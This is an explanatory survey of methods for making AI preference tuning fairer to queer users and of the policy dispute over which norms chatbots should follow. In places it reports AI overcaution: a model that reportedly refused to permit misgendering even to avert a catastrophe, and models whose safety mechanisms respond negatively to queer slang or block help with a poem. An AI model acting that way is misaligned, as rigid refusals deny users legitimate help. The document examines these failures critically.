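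Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to find hidden groups in data. Steps 4 and 5 pursue the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$ and the other symbols have the same meaning as in RLHF.

The formula does not depend on group size. In the coming-out example, 95 per cent of raters tended to prefer an honest talk soon (answer A) and 5 per cent strongly preferred finding somewhere to stay first (answer B). Suppose each group's scores average zero, so that the majority gives A 0.69 and B −0.69, while the minority gives A −1.10 and B 1.10. If the reference model makes both answers equally likely, MaxMin keeps them equally likely. Pooling with $\beta = 0.1$ would favour A by 134,000 to 1.

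But the result depends on where zero is set on each group's scale, and the raters' comparisons can't determine that. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score from one group would leave that group's predicted choices unchanged but make it look well served. If each group's less preferred answer scores zero, the tuned model gives A 61 per cent of the time, but if each group's preferred answer scores zero, it gives A 39 per cent. A developer who uses MaxMin therefore has to decide how one group's dissatisfaction compares with another's.

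Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on three pairs of groups simulated by GPT-4, including the pair in which one group wanted answers for schoolchildren and the other wanted answers for PhD students. The algorithm sorted all the simulated raters into the correct groups within four rounds. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 rated the tuned model's answers above the starting model's by each group's standard.

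| Pair of groups | One reward model, groups 10 to 1 | One reward model, equal groups | MaxMin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School or PhD level | 55.1 / 45.1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
| Second pair | 54.0 / 46.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| Third pair | 56.0 / 45.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

MaxMin looks much better than a single reward model trained on rater groups in a 10-to-1 ratio, but its reward models were trained on equal numbers of raters from each group. The middle column is a fairer comparison, and there MaxMin's advantage for the second group is 8, 2 and 3 points. Each test used only 50 prompts, so differences this small could be due to chance.

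The method also protects whichever group it finds, even a cluster of raters who are hostile to gay people.

### When the minority is small

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with GPT-2 and varied the minority's share of the data. MaxMin performed worse for the minority as that share shrank, and the groups reached rough parity only when the share was about 20 per cent. That is more than double Gallup's estimate of the LGBTQ+ share of US adults. Of the population estimates given earlier, only the one for Americans under 30 exceeds 20 per cent, and transgender people are a much smaller group.

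This happens because each reward model learns only from its own group. Its error varies roughly inversely with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a model trained on a hundredth as many comparisons as another has about ten times the error. Accuracy therefore depends on how many comparisons a group supplies rather than on its share of the data. A minority that supplied 5 per cent of a million comparisons might do well, and the 20 per cent threshold comes from one task with one small model. But few preference datasets contain many judgments on queer topics from queer people.

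SharedRep-RLHF uses a reward model with a layer shared by all groups, which scores an answer on several traits, such as brevity or warmth. Each group has its own weights for those traits. Because the shared layer is trained on everyone's choices, the model needs a minority group's choices only to learn how much each trait matters to that group.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews and school maths problems. In the maths task, the simulated majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the average score of the tuned model's answers, measured by the true preferences the researchers had assigned to the minority.

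| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A model tuned on the groups' true standards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. When the minority's share was 1 per cent, SharedRep closed about half the gap between MaxMin's reviews score and that model's. On maths, SharedRep did better than MaxMin for the smallest minorities but worse at 15 and 20 per cent. Its maths score also fell as the minority supplied more data. The theory doesn't predict this fall, so it is hard to know how much of the pattern would recur in a second run.

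Mukherjee and colleagues also prove a guarantee that every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This can't hold for every group, because the weights of a group that supplied no comparisons can't be learned from other people's choices.

The method should help queer users most where their preferences combine familiar traits in unusual proportions, such as more caution and less cheerfulness in advice about coming out. It should help least where their preferences depend on something other raters never judge or notice, such as whether a slur in a poem is reclaimed, because the shared layer would have little to learn from. Both experiments gave the groups a trait in common, which suits a method built on shared traits.

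### Giving groups different weights in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the worst-off principle to its loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{g}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison, increases its group's weight according to the model's loss on that comparison, and updates the model using the new weight. A correction for group size stops large groups from gaining weight just because the algorithm draws their comparisons more often. Groups whose preferences the model keeps predicting badly therefore end up with the most weight in training.

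Ramesh and colleagues report that their method improved results for the worst-served groups and reduced differences between groups on data from global opinion surveys. They warn that focusing on the worst-served groups may lower average performance, and they tried a compromise between the two goals.

A group's loss can be high because its members disagree, even when the model isn't neglecting them. If a group splits evenly between two answers, no model can bring the group's average loss below 0.69, but if it splits nine to one, the loss can fall to 0.33. The algorithm would keep adding weight to the evenly divided group even after the model had learned all it could from the group's choices. Queer raters could be such a group on some topics, given how little the IYKYK annotators agreed about slurs.

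*TPO* (2026) addresses group-robust training's assumption that each group's preferences stay the same between training and use. Queer language changes quickly enough for this assumption to matter. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps the group weights unchanged and judges each answer relative to the rewards of its own preference group, so that one group's scoring habits don't override another's.

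### Training on text about queer people

Another approach is to train the model on different text. In *PRIDE*, Menke and Hagendorff (2025) trained three open models on 91,805 US news articles about queer topics and tested them on an extended version of WinoQueer. They compared two training methods that need little compute, low-rank adapters and soft prompts. Low-rank adapters are small sets of extra weights, here about 0.04 per cent of the model's total, that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. Soft prompts are trainable vectors, here ten, placed before the user's text.

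The table gives the bias scores for gender identities, where 50 is balanced.

| Model | Before | Low-rank adapters | Soft prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.8 | 58.8 | 73.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.8 | 44.1 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.9 | 21.1 | 75.9 |

The adapters had the larger effect, but it wasn't always an improvement. Gemma went from 25 points above the balanced score to 29 points below it, which Menke and Hagendorff call over-correction. The averages also obscured opposite changes in the scores for individual terms. In Llama, the score for "transgender" rose from 80.5 to 84.7 while the overall score fell by 16 points. In Mistral, the score for "gay" fell from 96.9 to 16.6.

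Such large swings could mean that the models lost their stereotypes, or only that the news articles changed which words they predict after "gay". Harmless control sentences would help distinguish these two explanations, both here and in the implicit-reward test of DPO.

The people who wrote the text were not necessarily queer either. Menke and Hagendorff describe it as "outsider-authored journalism". They had also planned to use a collection of tweets, but couldn't recover them because Twitter had closed its academic access.

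In their German study, Morch and Braun trained eight small models on 2,208 posts from queer and queer-friendly servers on Mastodon, a social network, together with articles on queer topics from the left-wing newspaper *taz*. The average bias score fell by 1.3 points on the translated WinoQueer pairs and by 9.6 points on the pairs from their survey of queer German speakers.

Part of the second reduction came from models moving past the balanced score of 50. BLOOM, for example, went from 56 to 36. The average model's distance from 50 fell from 12.5 points to 9.8, a much smaller gain. The two test sets could also produce opposite results for the same model. For transgender people, the score of Meta's OPT rose by 12 points on the translated pairs and fell by 64.5 on the survey pairs.

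Who wrote the training text may matter as much as its subject. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which introduces a dataset of queer slang, compared small models trained on 25 mixtures of pretraining text. It suggests that outsiders often wrote the queer slang in such text or used it with hostility, so a model may learn stereotypes along with the vocabulary. Harmless examples from within the community could reduce both kinds of error. With every mixture, the models handled the slang of queer people of colour worse than that of white queer people, so text from one part of the community may not help models handle the slang of another.

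The models learned to continue articles and posts, and nobody judged which of two answers was better, so none of this training was preference tuning. The tests don't show how a chatbot would answer a queer user, or whether the changes would last through a later round of tuning on ordinary raters' preferences. Retesting should also include other minorities, since training aimed at one group can harm others.

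### Answers that allow for disagreement

The methods so far look for one better model of what people want. Pluralistic alignment instead treats disagreement as something a model should represent. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of this goal:

- Overton pluralism means covering the range of views that people hold. A chatbot might tell the sixteen-year-old why some people recommend coming out soon and others recommend waiting.
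- Steerable pluralism means following a perspective that someone specifies, such as putting safety before openness.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Each method can fail queer users in a different way. A reply that covers every common view of transgender people will include the view that they are deluded. A model that matches the population's spread of opinion can predict survey results, but it would still give a queer teenager one answer drawn at random from that spread.

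A model can also closely match the preferences of a whole population while completely failing a minority. In the coming-out example, 76.5 per cent of all raters choose A. A model that copied only the majority would choose A 80 per cent of the time, which differs from the population's figure by 3.5 points and from the minority's by 70.

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026. Nine of the studies that met their criteria tested steering a model towards a social subgroup, and five tested matching a subgroup's spread of opinion. They found none that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a subgroup, such as disagreements among queer people about coming out.

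Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tried to match a population's opinions without training on survey answers. For each question and country, a language model picks relevant traits and combines them into groups, such as older religious women. It writes several perspectives for each group. A model then predicts how someone with each perspective would answer, and the method averages the predictions. On 28,763 combinations of country and question, and on a subset about health, its predictions were 8.4 to 26.4 per cent closer to real survey results than those of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that represents each broad community with a single viewpoint.

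Counting every group equally worked slightly better overall than weighting groups by size, apparently because the predictions were worse for larger groups. The result is therefore less encouraging for minorities than it sounds. The available traits were age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity. Sexual orientation was not included, so the method can't form a group of gay or bisexual people under either weighting.

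Steering is difficult even with a good description of a group. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) gave 17 models a profile of a Reddit community and asked which of about four comments its users had rated highest. The best model was right 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was lower for small communities. Newer models may do better, and Reddit votes can come from visitors as well as members, but the result makes it risky to assume that naming a small queer community is enough for a chatbot to know its preferences.

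### Principles chosen by the public

Another option is to change who writes the rules that an AI judge applies. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 US adults in 2023 to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. On the BBQ bias benchmark, the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine categories, which include sexual orientation and gender identity. The two models scored about the same on language and maths tests.

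The BBQ result is promising but narrow. The public's principles emphasize impartiality more, which could lower the bias score simply by making a model answer "unknown" more often.

Voting also gives queer people no special say over principles that mainly affect them. If most voters had no view on reclaimed slurs, the final list of principles might not mention the slurs, and if most voters disliked them, the list might forbid them. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a collective constitution can be valuable without preserving the full range of disagreement. A developer could ask queer people to draft the principles on queer topics, much as the T3 workshops produced a list of harms, but it would still have to decide what to do when the drafters disagreed.

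### When nobody knows who is queer

Group-based methods can protect queer people only if a developer can identify their judgments. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* explains why sexual orientation and gender identity are often missing from data. Data collectors may not think to ask, asking may be illegal, or the answers may put someone in danger. Sexual orientation and gender identity can also change over time and between settings, so a fixed label may be wrong even when the person gave it honestly.

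Methods differ in whether they need group information from users. MaxMin needs to sort raters into groups for training, but the finished model treats all users alike, so users don't have to disclose anything. Group-robust DPO adds the group to the prompt, so users must disclose their group to get the full benefit.

Explicit identity labels are the simplest option for raters. A developer can recruit queer raters who consent to the use of their answers, and can store those answers without names. But queer people willing to identify themselves to a technology company may differ from those who aren't willing. For example, someone who is out to everybody may give different advice about coming out than someone who is out to nobody.

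Some methods, such as MaxMin, infer groups of raters from their choices. This needs several informative choices from each person. If each rater makes only one comparison and response A wins 76.5 per cent of the time, the result is equally consistent with two opposed groups and with a population in which everyone picks A 76.5 per cent of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites work by Chidambaram and colleagues showing that pairwise choices alone may not separate hidden groups, which is a reason to collect richer feedback.

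In the coming-out example, a rater who chooses B once has a 19 per cent chance of belonging to the minority, and one who chooses B on three similar prompts has an 83 per cent chance. But fewer than one in 600 comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset mention a TGNB identity, so a rater would have to judge more than 1,800 of them, on average, to see three. The algorithm would probably sort people by something that affects far more of their choices, such as a preference for short answers, and scatter queer raters across the clusters. If it did find a queer cluster, it would have listed people as probably queer without their consent.

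Some methods work without knowing who belongs to which group. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* describes distributionally robust optimisation, which limits how bad the result can be for any group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) cites related methods that look for hidden minorities among the examples a model gets most wrong. In preference data, those examples would include many ordinary mistakes and changes of mind, since most of the votes for B in the coming-out example come from the majority.

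Letting users state their own preferences avoids most of these problems. The teenager could write, "Assume my parents might react badly, and give me practical steps," without naming an identity. The request applies to one person, so the chatbot doesn't have to guess what nonbinary people want, and the user can change it at any time. However, users have to do this themselves and know what to ask for. A teenager who hasn't considered the risk of losing a home won't ask for advice about it. Saved preferences can also reveal a secret to anyone who shares the account.

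### Personalising without stereotyping

A chatbot that knows a user is queer may serve a stereotype instead of the person. If it learns that someone is a lesbian and begins suggesting Pride events in reply to questions about tax, it has adapted to her without helping her. Wu and Bodhwani argue that researchers should therefore measure whether a model moves towards the group's real answers, not just whether it moves:

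$$\Delta_g = D\big(P_0, P_H^g\big) - D\big(P_{s=g}, P_H^g\big)$$

Here $P_H^g$ is the distribution of answers that members of group $g$ give, $P_0$ is the model's distribution without group information, $P_{s=g}$ is its distribution when the prompt names the group, and $D$ is a measure of distance. If 60 per cent of queer respondents prefer a direct answer to a question, a model that gives a direct answer 50 per cent of the time is off by 10 points. If naming the group raises the model's figure to 90 per cent, it overshoots and is off by 30 points, so $\Delta_g$ is −20 points.

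Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing questions on which groups hardly differ. For example, a model that knows a user is bisexual should explain a train timetable exactly as it would to anyone else, and any change in its answer would reflect a group difference that doesn't exist. $\Delta_g$ is a group average, so even when it is positive, a queer user who disagrees with most other queer people could be worse off for having disclosed their identity.

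Queer people have had little part in testing any of these methods. The MaxMin and SharedRep experiments used simulated groups. The studies that retrained models on news articles and posts tested them for stereotypes that queer people had reported, but those people didn't judge the retrained models. Demographic Pluralism used national surveys, and CommunityBench used Reddit votes. None of these studies asked queer people whether they preferred a chatbot's answers before or after the change.

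## Disagreement over which norms a model should follow

Making preference tuning fairer requires a standard for what counts as a fair answer, and people disagree about that standard in ways that more data won't resolve. Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks, "Is being nonbinary real?" A model could say yes and explain, or it could also mention that many people don't believe anyone can be neither a man nor a woman. Some readers would think that mentioning this insults the teenager, and others would think that leaving it out takes a side.

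### Four views of a fair answer

In GLAAD's June 2026 framework for AI companies, its president, Sarah Kate Ellis, writes that "neutrality is no longer an option." She objects to training data that treat queer lives as "fringe" or equal rights as "controversial", and argues that this threatens queer people's health, safety and legal recognition. The transgender and nonbinary people who helped write the T3 list of harms made a similar complaint about chatbots that present their existence as debatable. A nonbinary teenager who asks about dating and first has to read the case against nonbinary identity receives worse service than a straight teenager who simply gets an answer, even if every sentence is accurate.

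GLAAD also argues that following medical consensus and human rights standards is a matter of accuracy, not political bias. Its detailed case study is conversion therapy, where the medical consensus is strong. The argument is less helpful for deciding who should compete in women's sport, because people who fully accept transgender women still disagree on this. Critics can also point out that GLAAD recommends that companies consult and pay outside experts, including organisations like itself.

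Many people believe, for religious or other reasons, that sex is fixed and determines who is a man or a woman. Conservative critics argue that a chatbot that corrects this belief as a simple error teaches one side's view while appearing only to inform. People who expect a lecture may also stop asking questions. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a White House executive order from July 2025, gives the example of a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The scenario is unrealistic, but the answer suggests that training had turned a courtesy into a rule without exceptions. Preference tuning can have this effect because it can turn a modest majority among raters into near-certainty in the model's answers.

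This argument supports a user's freedom to dissent, but it doesn't justify giving worse help to a nonbinary user who never asked for the dissenting view.

A third view is that models should stay neutral on contested questions. A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) offers a working definition, under which a model's default answers must not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user asks for a particular perspective. Supporters can argue that no company has a mandate to settle moral disputes for its users. Minorities have their own reason to want neutrality, because a company that builds in values friendly to them today could build in hostile ones after a change of owner or government.

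The difficulty is deciding which questions are contested. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to be neutral about whether women should vote. A developer who treats the reality of nonbinary people as either an open or a settled question has already made a judgment about them.

The fourth view is that a chatbot should give different answers to different users. A religious school and a queer youth centre could each set the chatbot's manner without imposing it on the other. This would end many disagreements over tone and emphasis, though a false medical claim would still be false whatever users prefer. The approach works less well for a teenager who has set no preferences and gets the default, or when an answer affects someone other than the user, as when a parent asks what to do about a child.

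### What the US government requires

The executive order permits federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

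The order mentions transgender topics only twice, both times in the opening section on its purpose. One mention is the "misgender" example, and the other is a list of concepts that the White House counts as DEI, which includes "transgenderism" alongside critical race theory and unconscious bias. Opponents of transgender rights often use that word to describe being transgender as a belief system, and the order does not define it. The order could be read narrowly, to mean that a model shouldn't volunteer theories of gender, or so broadly that any answer that accepts a transgender person's account of themselves could count as dogma. It isn't neutral between the two sides, because it names no conservative idea about sex as a dogma.

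On the day he signed the executive order, Trump said "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The order legally applies only to government purchases, and the White House writes that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. The order also told officials to let suppliers be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as a model's hidden instructions or specifications. It does not cover a chatbot on a teenager's phone, though a company that sells one model to everyone might adjust it for all customers. Nobody appears to have tested whether this has happened.

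Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into instructions for agencies. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing. The memo repeats both principles but leaves out "such as DEI", and it doesn't mention transgender topics. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their rules. They must ask suppliers for at least four things:

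- an acceptable use policy;
- a summary document about the model, system or data;
- guidance for users;
- a way to report answers that break the principles.

They may also ask for more, such as the results of prompt-pair tests, which compare a model's answers to matching questions from opposite political sides. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

Agencies have since applied the principles in different ways. The Energy Department's clause, from May 2026, requires tests for both demographic and ideological bias, and lets the department withhold payment if a contractor doesn't fix a failure. A contractor could meet part of that requirement by testing how its model treats queer people, which would produce evidence that advocates have long wanted. But the clause doesn't name the groups that the tests must cover, and the government approves the tests.

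The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, began with stronger wording. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from early in the year, named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of dogma. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to the "unbiased AI principles" in a revised draft.

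The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. An official who read "ideological" broadly could apply this test to a model that mentions gender identity without being asked.

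The order is still in force. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo in which the Defense Department calls compliance mandatory and supplies template wording for contracts. In late 2026, a supplier could therefore face a stricter clause from one agency than from another.

### A law about treatment instead of viewpoint

Canada approaches the subject through discrimination law. The Canadian Human Rights Act has covered sexual orientation since 1996 and gender identity or expression since 2017. It applies to the federal government and to industries such as banking and airlines, and similar provincial laws cover most other services and employers. In 2021 a British Columbia tribunal found that a restaurant had discriminated against a nonbinary server. A manager had persistently used the wrong pronouns for the server, and the restaurant fired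 the server for objecting.

The US order concerns the views a developer builds into a model, while the Canadian act concerns how an organisation treats a person. If a Canadian bank's chatbot kept calling a transgender customer "sir" after she had corrected it, she might have grounds for a complaint. The bank could avoid one by making sure the chatbot applied the correction, without adopting a theory of gender.

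The two systems don't necessarily conflict. A model that used the pronouns a customer asked for would be following that customer's prompt, which the US order allows, and would also avoid the Canadian complaint. The systems conflict only if US officials treat accepting a person's stated gender as an ideological judgment even when the person has asked for it. US law also protects gay and transgender people in some settings. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on sex discrimination at work covers them.

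### Which majority?

Critics often say that preference tuning imposes "majority norms", which could mean the norms of the people who wrote most of a model's pretraining text, of its annotators or of the public. These groups may all disagree. The published annotator pools, for example, contained a larger share of gay, lesbian and bisexual people than the populations of the countries they came from.

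Public opinion doesn't consistently favour one side either. In a February 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of US adults favoured protecting transgender people from discrimination in jobs, housing and public spaces, and the same share favoured banning gender-transition medical care for minors. A chatbot that followed the majority on both questions would anger GLAAD and many conservatives. It would also have to answer differently in other countries, and perhaps in the same country a few years later.

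Researchers can also use opinion polls to check whose views a model expresses. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to Pew questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models tuned on human feedback answered more like liberal and highly educated people than like older and religious ones. The base models had answered more like people with lower incomes and moderate politics, so tuning probably caused at least part of the shift.

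Later results are mixed. GLAAD itself lists ideological skew among its wider concerns about AI, citing *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025). In that study, about 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw most models as leaning left. The models seemed less slanted when the researchers told them to be neutral. But the open reward models that Elle tested in the same year came closest to the opinions of Southerners and people with less formal education.

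These studies used different measures. Westwood and colleagues asked readers how slanted an answer seemed, which depends on the reader as well as the model, while Elle compared scores with poll results. The models also predate those in use in late 2026, so the findings can't establish how today's chatbots lean.

### Liberal opinions and worse service

A model whose answers to opinion polls favour gay rights can still treat queer people badly. Liberal opinion is mostly the opinion of straight people. If a third of US adults were liberal, and that third included all of the 9 per cent who are LGBTQ+, 73 per cent of liberals would still be neither queer nor transgender. A model could match liberals' views on same-sex marriage perfectly and still give poor answers about what a lesbian couple needs from a fertility clinic.

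Polls also test only what a model endorses, which differed from what it did in Hirsch and colleagues' scheduling test. Sympathy can cause problems too. Supportive writing about queer people is often about discrimination, so a model trained on it may give every gay character a hostile relative. And a progressive rule against slurs can stop a queer poet from getting help with a poem that uses one.

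In *Guardrails, not Guidance*, Tint found that models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 replied more negatively to queer slang. Heteronormative prompts, which take heterosexuality for granted, could also trigger the models' safety mechanisms and draw neutral or corrective replies. A queer user could fairly object to the negative replies, and a conservative user to the corrections. Training the models to express fewer liberal opinions might satisfy the conservative user, but it would not help the queer user.

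### A request about pronouns

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to announce the promotion of an employee, Sam, who uses "they". GLAAD's framework has no specific rule for pronoun requests, so the first row of this table applies the framework's general position. The other rows do the same for the other three views.

| View | "Sam uses 'they'. Write the announcement." | "Sam uses 'they', but write 'she'." |
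| --- | --- | --- |
| Queer identities are not up for debate | Use "they" | Object, because this misgenders Sam |
| Models shouldn't impose a view of gender | Use "they", as the user asked | Use "she", without a lecture |
| Neutral by default | Use "they" | Use "she", perhaps noting the mismatch |
| Different answers for different users | Use "they" | Use "she", unless the employer has set a rule |

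All four views can accept "they" in the first request, which is probably by far the more common of the two. When a chatbot gets that request wrong, it is usually because of a lack of skill, as with ChatGPT's early mistakes with neopronouns, and developers can fix that without settling any moral question.

The main disagreement is over the second request. For many queer people, a pronoun is like a name, and using the one a person has chosen is ordinary courtesy. Many conservatives see "she" as a statement about someone's sex, and think a chatbot that refuses to write it is forcing the user to say something false. Researchers can measure how much misgendering distresses people, which should affect how seriously a developer takes it, but they can't measure whether the manager owes Sam the courtesy.

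Circumstances matter too. Sam and Sam's colleagues will read the announcement, which gives the chatbot a good reason to at least mention the problem. That reason would be much weaker if the manager were writing in a private diary.

Neutrality is hardest when the user hasn't mentioned pronouns. If someone asks for a summary of a transgender woman's career, the model must write "she", "he" or "they", or awkwardly repeat her name, and every choice will look partisan to somebody. The pronoun she uses for herself is a reasonable default, because it matches most published accounts of her life and users who object can ask for something else.

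### A parent asks about conversion therapy

A parent writes, "My son just told me he's gay. Should we try conversion therapy?" Part of this question has a factual answer. There is no good evidence that conversion therapy changes sexual orientation, and studies link it to depression and suicide attempts. Medical organisations have condemned it. GLAAD reports that the United Nations has compared it to torture, but its source is a statement by an independent UN expert, not a decision by UN member states.

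In this case, the four views should lead to more similar answers than their supporters might expect. GLAAD wants the chatbot to tell the parent that conversion therapy is discredited and harmful. The US order requires truthfulness and scientific inquiry, so a chatbot that listed conversion therapy as one option among several, as GLAAD alleges Llama 4 did, would violate the order's first principle. A neutral chatbot shouldn't give a finding and its denial equal weight just because they have different political supporters. A personalised chatbot could change its tone or suggest a support group from the family's own church, but the evidence would stay the same, and the son, who isn't part of the conversation, would still bear the consequences.

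The parent may also believe that same-sex relationships are wrong. No clinical trial can test that belief, and conservative critics can fairly object if the chatbot treats it as an illness or refuses to discuss it. A good reply could say plainly that the treatment doesn't work and can do harm, then explain how religious parents have stayed close to gay children while keeping their beliefs. Some advocates would find that too gentle, since a son can suffer from his parents' disapproval even if he never sees a therapist, but a parent who feels insulted may close the chat and call the therapist.

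The question is harder if the child has come out as transgender, because people disagree about which kinds of therapy count as conversion. In 2022, Canada made it a crime to subject someone to conversion therapy or to advertise it. The law defines conversion therapy by its aim of making someone heterosexual or cisgender. It exempts therapy that helps people explore their identity, as long as the therapist doesn't assume that one outcome is better. A chatbot could use the same distinction to help a parent choose a therapist, by suggesting that the parent find out whether the therapist has a result in mind before meeting the child.

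Medical treatment for transgender minors raises a further problem because the evidence is disputed. The Cass Review in England judged the research on puberty blockers and hormones for under-18s to be weak, while many US medical associations have supported access to them. A chatbot should describe that uncertainty accurately, including the objections to the review. Better studies may reduce the uncertainty, but they won't determine how much risk is acceptable in the meantime, or whether the teenager, the parents, the doctor or the legislature should decide.
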